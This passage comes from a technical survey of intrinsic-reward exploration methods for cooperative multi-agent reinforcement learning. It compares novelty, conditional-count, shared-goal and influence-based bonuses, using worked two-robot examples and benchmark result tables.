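The lowest-error bonus in the table comes from an earlier idea, that agents should take account of what their teammates have already explored. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent i a novelty function fᵢ and applied every agent's function to every agent's observation. In their grid tasks the function was

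fᵢ(o) = 1/N^0.7

where N is the number of times that agent i has visited the cell. They then combined the values into five kinds of bonus:

- **Independent** pays agent i its own novelty, fᵢ(oᵢ).
- **Minimum** pays the lowest novelty that any agent assigns to the place, minⱼ fⱼ(oᵢ), so only places that no one knows are worth much.
- **Covering** pays an agent only where the place is newer to it than to the average agent.
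- **Burrowing** pays an agent only where the place is more familiar to it than to the average agent.
- **Leader-follower** gives one agent the burrowing bonus and the rest the covering bonus.

Suppose the first robot has visited a cell once and the second robot ten times. The cell's novelty is 1 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second, with an average of 0.6. The minimum bonus gives either robot 0.2. Covering rewards only the first robot, whose novelty is above the average, and burrowing rewards only the second, whose novelty is below it. Burrowing makes an agent continue into a region it has already started exploring, where it may find places that no teammate has seen. The agent stops when the region is exhausted, somewhat like a depth-first search.

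Iqbal and Sha wanted any such bonus to follow two rules. It should never rise because an agent has become more familiar with a place, and it should shrink to zero once the place is no longer new to the agent receiving it. Covering, which rewards an agent only for places that are newer to it than to the average agent, seems to break the first rule. If a teammate keeps visiting a cell, the average novelty falls, and an agent that was receiving no bonus there can start to receive one.

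The best bonus depends on the task, which the designer may not understand in advance. Iqbal and Sha therefore trained a separate set of policies for each bonus and added a controller that picks one set at the start of every episode. It picks set j with probability proportional to exp(φⱼ), where the score φⱼ rises when an episode's extrinsic return beats the running average. An entropy term keeps the controller from settling on one set too early. The algorithm can recompute every kind of bonus from stored observations, so all the policies learn from one shared buffer, and trying five bonuses takes no more experience than trying one.

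In the tests, agents collected treasures scattered around a map. They had to find all the treasures between them, or all collect the same one, or each collect its own. These are the average numbers of treasures that two agents found, out of a possible two:

| Bonus | Grid: all treasures | Grid: same treasure | Grid: own treasure | VizDoom: all treasures | VizDoom: same treasure | VizDoom: own treasure |
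|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.64 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.93 | 0.20 |
| Controller | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.23 | 1.64 |

Bonuses that spread the agents out worked when the agents had to divide the map between them, and the leader-follower bonus worked when they had to end up in the same place. The grid tasks aren't entirely comparable, because the trapdoors that sent agents back to the start opened much less often in the same-treasure and own-treasure tasks, which made exploration easier there. The controller did well without information about which task it faced. It did worst on the same-treasure task, where it found 1.80 treasures with three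 agents on the grid while leader-follower found all three. Iqbal and Sha suspect that committing early to one way of exploring helps in such tasks, while their controller spends the early part of training trying all five.

Iqbal and Sha also tested a joint-count bonus, the inverse of the number of times all agents had jointly occupied their current positions. Agents learned more slowly with it than with Iqbal and Sha's method on all three two-agent tasks. But these tasks don't require agents to be in particular places at the same step, so they suit bonuses that depend on where one agent stands. None of the five bonuses would reward the robots for reaching both plates together. The minimum bonus could even do harm, because if one robot explored the area around its partner's plate first, the partner would have little incentive to go there.

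*Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same division of labour with a single objective. Its agents explore before they have any task, and they maximise the entropy, or evenness, of the team's combined distribution of visits. The team can achieve this if every agent covers everything evenly, or if groups of agents cover different regions that together make up the whole. Agents can therefore specialise without being told where to go. Like the minimum bonus, the objective does not account for which agents are where at the same time, because it averages over them.

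### Counting combinations one agent at a time

Counting can take account of teammates without treating the whole team as one large agent. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, arranged the agents in a fixed order during training. At each step, agent 1 picks an action, agent 2 picks an action knowing the choice of agent 1, and so on, and then all of them act at once. Agent i chooses the action aᵢ with the highest value of

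Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) + c √( 2 log N(s, a₍<ᵢ₎) / N(s, a₍<ᵢ₎, aᵢ) )

Here τᵢ is the agent's action history, a₍<ᵢ₎ is the actions chosen by the agents before it, N counts how often a combination has occurred in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. The formula comes from UCT, a method for searching game trees, and each agent corresponds to one level of the tree.

Suppose a state has occurred 200 times. The first robot moved right 100 times and left 100 times. The second robot moved up 100 times and down 100 times, but only 5 of its moves down came when the first robot moved right. If the second robot counted only its own actions, moving up and moving down would each have a bonus of √(2 log 200 / 100), or 0.33 (with c = 1). Once the first robot has chosen to move right, the conditional bonus is √(2 log 100 / 5), or 1.36, for moving down and 0.31 for moving up, which encourages the second robot to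 try the rare combination.

The method, COE, also adds count bonuses to the team reward and the learning target, so that the Q-values stay optimistic for combinations the team has seldom tried. After training, the agents drop the bonuses and act on their own Q-values.

Zhao and colleagues added COE to QMIX, a value-factorisation method, and tested it on nine tasks. They also tested versions that replaced the conditional counts with counts of each agent's own actions, or with a reward bonus for rare joint actions. The table gives average returns on the six sparse tasks, and the win rate on a StarCraft map where three units fight five. (EMC is a prediction-error method that comes up below.)

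| Task | QMIX, no bonus | EMC | Own-action counts | Joint-action bonus | COE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
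| Foraging, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| StarCraft, 3 against 5 (win rate) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

This comparison is fairer than most in the field because every method used the same QMIX agent and tuning procedure. COE came first in all seven rows, but its lead over the nearest rival was within the margin of error in Sparse Spread and the easiest foraging task. Scores on the larger foraging maps were low, so much of the problem remained unsolved.

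A simpler experiment isolates the effect of the conditional counts. Eight agents each choose one of three actions, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. One combination is rewarded with probability 0.9 and all the others with a lower probability. Agents with conditional counts quickly found the best combination. Agents that counted only their own actions found it slowly, and their results varied widely across the 50 runs. Making the agents' reward estimates conditional as well made little difference.

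COE's main drawback is that storing counts for combinations of state and joint action takes a lot of memory when there are many combinations. It uses hashing to group similar states together, which reduces the number of counts. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) also works on the team's joint observations, and rewards each agent according to its marginal contribution to exploring them. This directly addresses the problem of the idle robot, since a robot that adds nothing to the team's novelty should receive little reward.

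### Picking a shared goal

Most of a team's joint positions don't matter to its task. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that must push a heavy box to a wall. On a 15-by-15 grid, the two agents and the box have 15⁶, or about 11 million, joint positions. The reward depends only on the box's position, and the box has only 225 possible positions. Exploring those is therefore far more efficient than exploring all the joint positions.

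Their method, CMAE, has to discover which parts of the state matter. It starts with projections, each of which keeps one variable of the state and ignores the rest, such as one agent's horizontal position. For each projection k, it counts how often each value has occurred and computes how evenly the visits are spread:

ηₖ = −Σ pₖ(s) log pₖ(s) / log |Sₖ|

Here pₖ(s) is the share of visits that went to value s, and |Sₖ| is the number of possible values. An evenness of 1 means the team has visited all values equally. CMAE is more likely to pick projections with low evenness, and it gradually adds projections with two or more variables.

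After picking a projection, the algorithm samples a batch of states from stored experience and chooses the one whose projected value is rarest. This state becomes the shared goal, and exploration policies learn to reach it together for a bonus. The team has reached the state at least once before, since it comes from stored experience, so the approach is somewhat like Go-Explore, which returns to states in its archive. A separate set of policies learns the real task from the same data. The agents act on a mixture of the exploration and task policies, and the share of exploration falls to zero during training.

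Liu and colleagues proved how much a shared goal helps in a simple game where two players can choose any combination of actions directly. If there are m combinations, players who agree on the least-tried one at each step see all of them in m steps, while players who choose independently at random need about m ln m. If the two robots could jump to any pair of cells, covering all 10,000 pairs would take 10,000 steps with shared goals and about 98,000 without. When the payoff depends on only one player's action, searching each player's actions separately reduces the time from the order of l² to the order of l, where l is the number of actions per player.

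The two-plate reward depends on all four coordinates, so projections wouldn't reduce the final search much. Liu and colleagues used projections of fewer than four variables in all their experiments. The method suits tasks where the reward depends on a small part of the state, as with the box.

In Pass, one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other goes through, and the second agent must then do the same for the first from the far side. CMAE solved Pass, a harder version with four rooms, and the box task in every run within 3 million steps. Plain Q-learning, Q-learning with a count bonus, and two methods that reward agents for influencing each other all scored zero on the three tasks. With win-only rewards in StarCraft, CMAE won 48% of battles between three units a side, though with large differences between runs, while the best rival won 12%. CMAE's win rate fell to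 9% when it explored the full state instead of projections. On the map with three units against five, neither CMAE nor any rival won a battle. COE's 45% on that map came with the standard dense reward, so the two results aren't comparable.

### Predicting the value of an action

Another approach looks for novelty in what the agents expect to earn. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, used the Q-values that a factorised method learns for each agent. Although an agent computes its Q-values from its own action history, centralised training adjusts them using the team reward, so they also reflect how its teammates behave. In their method, EMC, a separate module learns Q-values from the extrinsic reward alone, and a second network, the predictor, tries to match them. The team's bonus is the average mismatch over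 N agents:

rₜⁱ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Q̃ᵢ(τᵢ, ·) − Qᵢ(τᵢ, ·)‖

Here Q̃ᵢ is the prediction for agent i's Q-values, and the dot stands for all its possible actions. In the two-plate example, the value of standing on a plate rose from 0.0067 to 0.67 once the partner had learned to wait on its own plate. The robot's position is not new, but a predictor that had learned the old value would now be wrong by 0.66. EMC would give a bonus there, so the change in the partner's behaviour would encourage the robot to return to the plate.

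This signal's weakness is that it depends on extrinsic reward. Until some reward arrives, the correct Q-values are zero everywhere, and the bonus can only reflect how well the predictor imitates a network that is still losing its random initial values. The bonus is then a rough measure of novelty, similar to RND, and carries no information about coordination.

EMC also has an episodic memory, which stores the best return the team has obtained from each region of the state space. Training pulls the team's Q-value towards this stored return as well as towards the usual target, so a single success can influence learning for a long time. The memory keeps the best outcome even if it was luck, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may cause problems in environments with random events.

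EMC's main illustration resembles the two plates. Two agents separated by a wall earn 10 if they reach their goal cells at the same step, and the team loses p if only one arrives. With a small penalty, RND-style bonuses on the global state or on local histories were enough for the agents to learn to win. With p = 2, only agents with EMC learned to win. The global bonus sent the agents everywhere without preference, and the local bonus kept them near the goals but not at the same time. However, the penalty may have helped EMC, because a lone arrival changes the Q-values around the goal before the team has ever succeeded. The two robots on their plates would get no such signal.

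EMC was the best method on six of 17 StarCraft maps, tied on most of the rest, and did worse on three. Removing the curiosity bonus made no difference on easy maps but made EMC fail on a very hard one. These battles have dense rewards, so they are a poor test of whether a method can find rare ones. EMC also did much worse in some later comparisons, as its 8% win rate in the COE table suggests.

### Telling teammates how new a place is

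If agents can't share their observations, they may still be able to share a number. In MACE, which Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, introduced, each agent computes the novelty u of its own new observation and sends it to the others during training. Every agent then receives the sum as a bonus:

bonus = Σⱼ uⱼ

Summing the novelties is meant to avoid discouraging a robot from staying in a familiar cell while its partner finds a new one, since the pair is then in a new state. But the sum fails in the case that matters for the two plates. If each robot has visited its plate 100 times, but never at the same time as the other, each novelty is 0.01 (with u = 1/N) and the sum is 0.02, although the joint position is completely new. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that no method can close it entirely with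 so little communication.

A further bonus rewards an agent for actions that lead teammates to new places. At the end of the episode, agent i can add up the discounted novelty zⱼ that teammate j collected after a given step. Its extra bonus for the action a it took at that step is

zⱼ · log [ p(a | o, zⱼ) / π(a | o) ]

The fraction is how often agent i takes this action when its teammate later finds that much novelty, divided by how often it takes the action in general, both from the same observation. Suppose a robot steps towards a switch 20% of the time overall, but 50% of the time in episodes where its partner goes on to collect a novelty of 5. The bonus for that step is then 5 × log 2.5, or 4.6. If the step had nothing to do with the partner's discoveries, the two percentages would match and the bonus would be zero. The next section discusses further questions about rewards for influence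 in general.

MACE's tests included Pass and two other grid tasks with doors and switches, three Overcooked kitchens, and three StarCraft maps with sparse rewards. The agents used independent PPO, with no shared critic or parameters. On the grid tasks, agents given a bonus for only their own novelty solved none of the tasks. A bonus for the sum of all agents' novelty did better, and adding the influence bonus did best. In Pass, the influence bonus was highest around the switch, where one agent can let the other through. In Overcooked, the sum mattered more than the influence bonus. Jiang and colleagues did not compare MACE with CMAE or EMC because, they said, those methods use far more information during training.

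*MIR* (2025) develops the same intuition by rewarding each agent for the novelty of its teammates' observations. Its motivating example is again a door, which one agent must unlock so that the other can reach the goal. *MIR* reports clear gains from adding this reward to existing exploration bonuses, and introduces MiniGrid-MA, a set of multi-agent grid tasks with sparse rewards.

### Reusing single-agent remedies

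Teams can also suffer from detachment, where an agent abandons a half-explored area because it has used up the bonus on the way there. *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Gajane, 2023) addresses this with I-Go-Explore, which combines ICM with Go-Explore. Each agent keeps exploring for a fixed number of extra steps at the end of an episode, starting from states it has already reached. This experience goes into the buffer the agents learn from.

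The test was a chase in which three predators hunt a faster prey, and all four agents learn with the method. Compared with ICM alone, the prey's average reward improved from −787 to −269, but each predator's reward fell from 16.8 to 8.9. With 10 extra steps instead of 50, the prey improved further, to −143, and the predators recovered to 14.1, still less than with ICM alone. Because both sides were learning, the predators may have done worse only because the prey got better at escaping. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that the method helps agents cooperate, since the predators are the only team. In shorter episodes, both sides did slightly worse with the method than with ICM.

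Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, gave the episodic half of the Never Give Up bonus to a team of pursuers chasing an evader that follows a fixed rule. They compared three ways of adapting it, with 15 runs for most versions:

- **Shared replay.** Pooling all the agents' experience in one buffer gave the best and most stable results.
- **Shared novelty.** A state stopped counting as new for everyone once k agents had visited it. With k = 1 this learned faster at first, but the ordinary version overtook it. With k = 2 or 3 it did worse.
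- **Different bonus weights.** Giving the three pursuers weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so that some would explore more than others, did no better than a weight of 0.1 for all.

In this test, sharing data helped more than coordinating curiosity did. But a single pursuer can catch the evader and earn the reward for everyone, so the task doesn't require a particular combination of positions. That makes it a poor test of whether teams need joint novelty. The test also used only one environment, with a fairly short training run of 200,000 steps.

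*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) goes further in adapting episodic novelty to teams. It measures novelty by successor distance, which reflects how far apart two states are in time.

### What the methods need during training

All these methods let the agents act on their own observations after training, but they differ widely in what they use before then:

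| Method | Learning algorithm | Information used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and Sha | Multi-agent soft actor-critic | Global state, all actions, and every agent's novelty estimate for every other agent's observation |
| Mixed Curiosity Module | COMA | All observations and actions |
| EMC | VDN, QMIX or QPLEX | Team reward, all action histories, and the global state for its memory |
| CMAE | Q-learning or QMIX | Global state, already split into meaningful variables |
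| COE | QMIX | Global state and all actions |
| MACE | Independent PPO | One number per step from each teammate |
| I-Go-Explore | MADDPG, an actor-critic method with centralised critics | All observations and actions, and stored trajectories to restart from |
| Multi-NGU (Hernandez and colleagues) | Deep Q-learning | None in the basic version, all agents' experience in the best one |

Iqbal and Sha's method works only if all agents have the same kind of observation, because each agent's novelty function has to evaluate what the others see. CMAE needs a state with separate entries for things like the position of a box, and a camera image has no such entries.

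*Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) criticises the field for relying on central signals, privileged communication or the global state, which agents lack once they act on their own. This matters little if training takes place in a simulator and the bonus is switched off afterwards, but it matters a great deal for robots that must keep exploring after deployment, because most of the bonuses in the table can't be computed from one robot's sensors. MACE comes close to doing without central information, but it still requires that every agent can communicate with every other agent at each step of training.

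## Does rewarding an agent's influence help a team cooperate?

A second kind of bonus rewards an agent for changing what its teammates do or the state they are in. MACE, in the last section, combined influence with novelty by rewarding influence that led teammates to new places, but a bonus can also reward influence alone. The reasoning is that agents cannot coordinate unless their actions depend on each other. For example, two robots carrying a table must each respond to the other's steps.

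### Measuring influence

To measure influence, the algorithm asks a counterfactual question: how would the others have acted, had this agent acted differently? Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into a bonus. Suppose agent k acts first, and agent j sees the action aₖ before choosing its own. The policy of agent j then gives a probability p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) for each of its actions, where sⱼ is what it observes. The algorithm works out the same probabilities for every other action ã that agent k could have taken, and averages them according to how likely agent k was to take each one:

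p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ)

This average is how agent j would behave if it paid no attention to agent k. The bonus for agent k is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, summed over its teammates:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different.

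Suppose the second robot in the two-plate example can see the first. When the first robot steps towards its plate, the second steps towards its own with probability 0.9. When the first steps away, that probability is 0.1. If the first robot does each half the time, the second steps towards its plate half the time on average, and the bonus for the first robot's step towards its plate is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

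The bonus, averaged over all the actions agent k might take, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is 0.37 here and would be zero if the second robot ignored the first.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the bonus. The first robot gets the same 0.37 for stepping away from its plate, because that step draws its partner away just as strongly. The bonus for stepping towards the plate also shrinks as the robot becomes reliable. If it steps towards its plate 90% of the time, the bonus for doing so falls to 0.025, while the bonus for the now unusual step away rises to 1.24. If the bonus weight is too high, the robot would get more total reward by sometimes stepping away.

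### Social influence among apple pickers

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games where five agents collect apples. Each agent keeps its own reward, so these are not teams with a team reward, and every agent is tempted to leave the work to others. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking ruins the supply. These are the total rewards of the whole group at the end of training:

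| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic agents without a bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence bonus beat the plain agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity aversion, however, requires agents to see each other's rewards, whereas influence requires them to see only each other's actions. The results come from five runs of each method at its best settings.

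One agent in Cleanup shows how influence can lead to cooperation, because it gained influence by informing its neighbours. It learned to move only when it was going for an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its neighbours, who could not see as far in that direction, learned that its movement meant apples were nearby.

In a simpler test, one agent was shut in a box, and another could either open the box or go on eating an unlimited supply of apples. Agents without the influence bonus never opened the box, while the agent with the bonus opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box earned it no apples, so this is clear evidence that an influence bonus can make one agent help another. However, freeing the trapped agent was the only powerful way to influence it in this test.

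### Influence on where a teammate can go

An agent can also affect its teammates without changing their decisions, for example by opening a door. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced two bonuses for this kind of influence. It also gives each agent a count bonus for its own exploration.

The first method, EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence), uses the mutual information between one agent's state and action and another agent's next state. The bonus for agent 1 is

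log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

The numerator is the probability of agent 2's next state s₂′ given what both agents did, and the denominator is its probability given only what agent 2 did. In the Pass task, one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open. Suppose agent 1 is on the switch in 1% of the steps when agent 2 tries the door. When agent 1 is there, agent 2 always gets through, and agent 1 earns log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. When agent 1 isn't there, agent 2 stays outside as usual, and agent 1 earns log(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

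EITI pays for opening any door, including one to an empty room. The second method, EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence), therefore takes account of what the new state is worth to the teammate:

u₂ + γ [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] V₂(s′)

Here u₂ is agent 2's curiosity bonus and V₂ is its value function, which counts both extrinsic reward and curiosity. For the open door, the bracketed term is 0.99. If agent 2 expects a return of 5 from the far room, agent 1 earns about 4.9 for letting it in. If the far room is worth nothing, agent 1 earns nothing beyond u₂ for opening the door. A new room has value at first because agent 2 is curious about it, but once that curiosity fades, only doors on the way to the task's reward keep their value.

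This difference shows up in secret-room, a maze with three locked rooms where the team earns a reward only when both agents reach one particular room. Only two of the six switch-door pairs matter. After 7,400 updates, EITI still rewarded the agents equally at all three doors, while EDTI had identified the two useful pairs, and its agents learned faster. In Pass, where every door matters, EITI found the important spots sooner than EDTI.

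The methods had a larger advantage in the box-pushing task from the last section. The box moves only if both agents push the same way at the same step, and all the rival methods struggled to earn any reward. In a third task, two agents could collect treasures worth 10 each or team up to fight a beast worth 300 that was too strong for one agent. Agents with the influence bonuses quickly learned to fight the beast, because being attacked together changed how fast each lost health.

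Wang and colleagues tested agents on Pass with the social influence bonus plus a curiosity bonus, and the agents did not learn the winning strategy. Adding the teammate's value function to an agent's reward did not work as a substitute either, because much of that value came from the teammate's own exploring. All these tasks are small grids with interactions that are easy to identify. The influence bonuses also seem to need a lot of experience, since two influence-based methods scored zero on Pass and similar tasks when Liu and colleagues limited training to 3 million steps.

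In the two-plate example, EITI would give no bonus if the robots can't block each other. Neither robot would affect where the other moves, so the fraction would always be 1 and its logarithm 0. The robots depend on each other only through the reward, which they have not yet found. EDTI's bonus would reduce to u₂, the partner's curiosity bonus, which the first robot does not affect.

### Paying each agent for its own contribution

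An agent's influence can also extend to the state of the whole team. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward each agent for its own effect on the next state, in a method called ICES. During training, a neural network learns a compressed description z′ of the next state. The contribution of agent i is

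D_KL[ p(z′ | s, **a**) ‖ p(z′ | s, **a**₋ᵢ) ]

where **a** is the joint action and **a**₋ᵢ is the joint action without agent i's part. If an event is random whatever the agent does, both distributions are the same and the contribution is zero, so ICES, like ICM, ignores noise that the agent can't affect but would still reward it for changing a television's channel.

ICES gives each agent a task policy, which learns only from the extrinsic reward, and an exploration policy, which learns only from the contribution bonus and can see the global state. In the football tests, agents followed the exploration policy for up to 20% of their steps at first and 5% later. ICES discards the exploration policies after training. The bonus therefore affects which experience the agents collect, but not the objective that the task policy learns to maximise.

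Both parts of the ICES design improved its results. In a football drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, ICES won over 60% of the time. A version that gave every agent the same reward, based on the whole team's contribution, won 40%, probably because the player with the ball matters far more than the others. On a StarCraft map, ICES won 60% of battles, but only 20% when its exploration policies could not see the global state. The StarCraft agents earned 10 for each enemy killed as well as a reward for winning, so their rewards were less sparse than if only winning had counted. They also received a small penalty for each step, because otherwise they tended to run away. ICES measures an action's effect only one step ahead, so it would miss an action that takes longer to affect the team.

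*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* compares an agent's actual observation oᵢ with a counterfactual one, õᵢ, which is simply its observation from the step before. The counterfactual represents an agent that did nothing. The reward starts from the difference

log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

where o₋ᵢ is what the teammates observe. To estimate it, a fixed random network compresses every observation to four numbers, and the algorithm counts how many of the agent's earlier observations in the episode lie close to each of the two. Teammates affect the result only through the distance that counts as close.

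As defined, the difference is high when the new observation is more typical than the old one. But the training algorithm reverses its sign before smoothing it into a positive number, so agents receive a larger bonus for less typical observations. For example, if the new observation has 2 close neighbours and the old one has 10, the agent receives 1.64. In the opposite case it receives 0.21. An agent whose observation doesn't change receives 0.69, which is more than it would receive for returning to familiar territory. The bonus therefore behaves much like an episodic novelty bonus and discourages idleness less than its definition suggests.

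The main test is still one of the closest in the literature to the two-plate example. Several rovers must observe a distant point of interest at the same time, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. With one point of interest and teams of three to six rovers, all of which had to be there at once, rovers with the new bonus learned the task, while those rewarded for the variety of their own observations failed. The gap was smaller with two points and larger teams. The method also did better in three particle environments with an adversary.

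These results, averaged over 10 runs, support the claim that individual novelty is not enough when a task needs the whole team. They don't show that the method beats other team-level bonuses, because it was compared only with individual novelty. In the rover tests, the designers also scaled the bonus by the value of a point of interest when a rover came near it, which gave the agents a hint about where to go. According to the paper, the method's estimates should become less accurate as teams grow.

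### When influence does harm

A bonus for immediate influence can reward an agent more for blocking a teammate than for helping it. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two predators chasing a prey. If one cuts across the other's path, it has a large immediate influence on the other's route but spoils the catch. If it gives way, it has little immediate influence, but the other predator reaches a better position a few steps later.

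EDTI only partly solves this problem. An agent can still earn some reward for trapping a teammate in a corridor from which the goal is reachable, because the trapped agent's state has a positive value. The reward is smaller than it would be for letting the teammate into a more valuable state.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in uncooperative ways, and suggest rewarding influence through messages instead of actions. A listener can ignore a message, and its own policy learns only from the task's reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it. They found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that misleads others loses its influence. These correlations don't establish that the messages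 raised the listeners' rewards, because better agents may also have been better listeners.

Rewarding influence can also keep a team on a mediocre plan. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two agents that can rescue one of three animals. The team earns 11 if both rescue animal A, 7 if both rescue B, and 5 if both rescue C, but it loses 30 if one goes for A and the other for B. Agents that always rescue C together are just as coordinated as agents that always rescue A together, so mutual information is no higher for the better plan. New agents rewarded for behaving like a pair that rescued C also settled on C.

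PMIC sorts episodes by their return. It raises the mutual information between the global state and the joint action in episodes that did better than the recent average, and lowers it in the rest. In the rescue game, this got agents out of an inferior plan they had followed for 2 million steps. But the method needs some successes to learn from. In the two-plate example, no episode before the first reward would beat the average, so PMIC would discourage coordination when the robots needed it.

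MAGIC judges each step instead of whole episodes. A learned model predicts the next few states twice, once with the agent's actual action and once with alternatives, and the bonus grows with the difference this makes to the teammates. MAGIC then multiplies the bonus by a gate between 0 and 1, which rises with the team's advantage in extrinsic reward, so influence pays little when the team's prospects get worse. Yu and colleagues tested what each part adds:

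| Version | Return in a predator-prey task | Average win rate on three StarCraft maps |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO without a bonus | not tested | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with the gate | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| Several steps ahead, without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Full method | 57.6 | 88.8% |

Harmful influence therefore hurts the team, but in these StarCraft battles it didn't cancel the benefit of the bonus, since even the ungated version beat MAPPO by almost nine points. Looking further ahead mattered more than the gate. Over six StarCraft maps, the full method won 86.0% of battles, compared with 73.3% for MAPPO, which has no bonus, and 69.4% for PMIC.

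The gate works well in these battles because rewards are frequent. In the two-plate example, though, the correct advantage is zero everywhere before the first reward, so the gate can't separate good influence from bad. The gate is also a single number for the whole team, so an agent that gets in the way still receives its bonus if its teammates make the step a good one.

Other recent methods try to direct influence towards the task. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, multiplies an agent's influence on another's next action by that action's value to the team. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on a few key parts of the state. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for changing selected parts of the state more than its policy would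 on average, and gives each part its own weight. *PIMAEX* (2025) combines influence with curiosity to encourage agents to explore together. Researchers also use the counterfactual question to divide the extrinsic reward itself among agents, which a later section covers.

### Noisy estimates

All these bonuses depend on probabilities that the algorithm has to estimate, usually while the agents' policies are changing. On small grids, Wang and colleagues counted how often each transition occurred, but the table of counts took 1.6 gigabytes per agent even for Pass. A small neural network needed less than a thousandth of that memory, though its estimates were noisier and the agents took slightly longer to learn. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's model of its teammates was unreliable when it couldn't see them, so they gave the bonus only for influencing visible teammates. They note that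 this may encourage agents to stay close together, even when the task doesn't require it.

Yu and colleagues measured how much bad estimates lowered MAGIC's win rate. On a StarCraft map with five units against six, MAGIC won 95.6% of battles. When they added heavy noise to its predictive model, MAGIC could barely distinguish influential actions from others, and its win rate fell to 82.4%, below MAPPO's 90.5% with no bonus. Over the three maps in the table, predicting three steps ahead gave the best result. At ten steps, prediction errors had built up so much that the win rate fell to 68.2%, again below MAPPO's.

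## How strong should a curiosity bonus be?

Novelty and influence bonuses both need a weight, β. If β is too small, the agents ignore the bonus and may never find the task's reward. If it is too large, they pursue the bonus and neglect the task, like the robot that watches television forever. A team can also fail in a milder way when one agent's exploration disrupts cooperation that the agents have already learned, and this disruption can outlast the bonus.

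### How a bonus breaks up a team

Suppose the two robots have learned to meet on their plates, which is worth 0.67 to each. The first robot then finds a corner it has seldom visited, where the bonuses add up to 0.8, and learns to go there instead. While it is away, the second robot gets no reward for standing on its plate. If the first robot is away half the time, going to the plate is worth only about 0.33 to the second, so a much smaller bonus is enough to draw it away too. By the time the novelty wears off and the first robot returns to its plate, the second may have stopped going to its own.

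*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* calls this coordination collapse. The second robot's learning algorithm receives only a lower return, so it cannot distinguish a teammate's detour, which might lead to something better, from a fault in the robot's own behaviour. The designer's added reward worsens the non-stationarity that every team faces.

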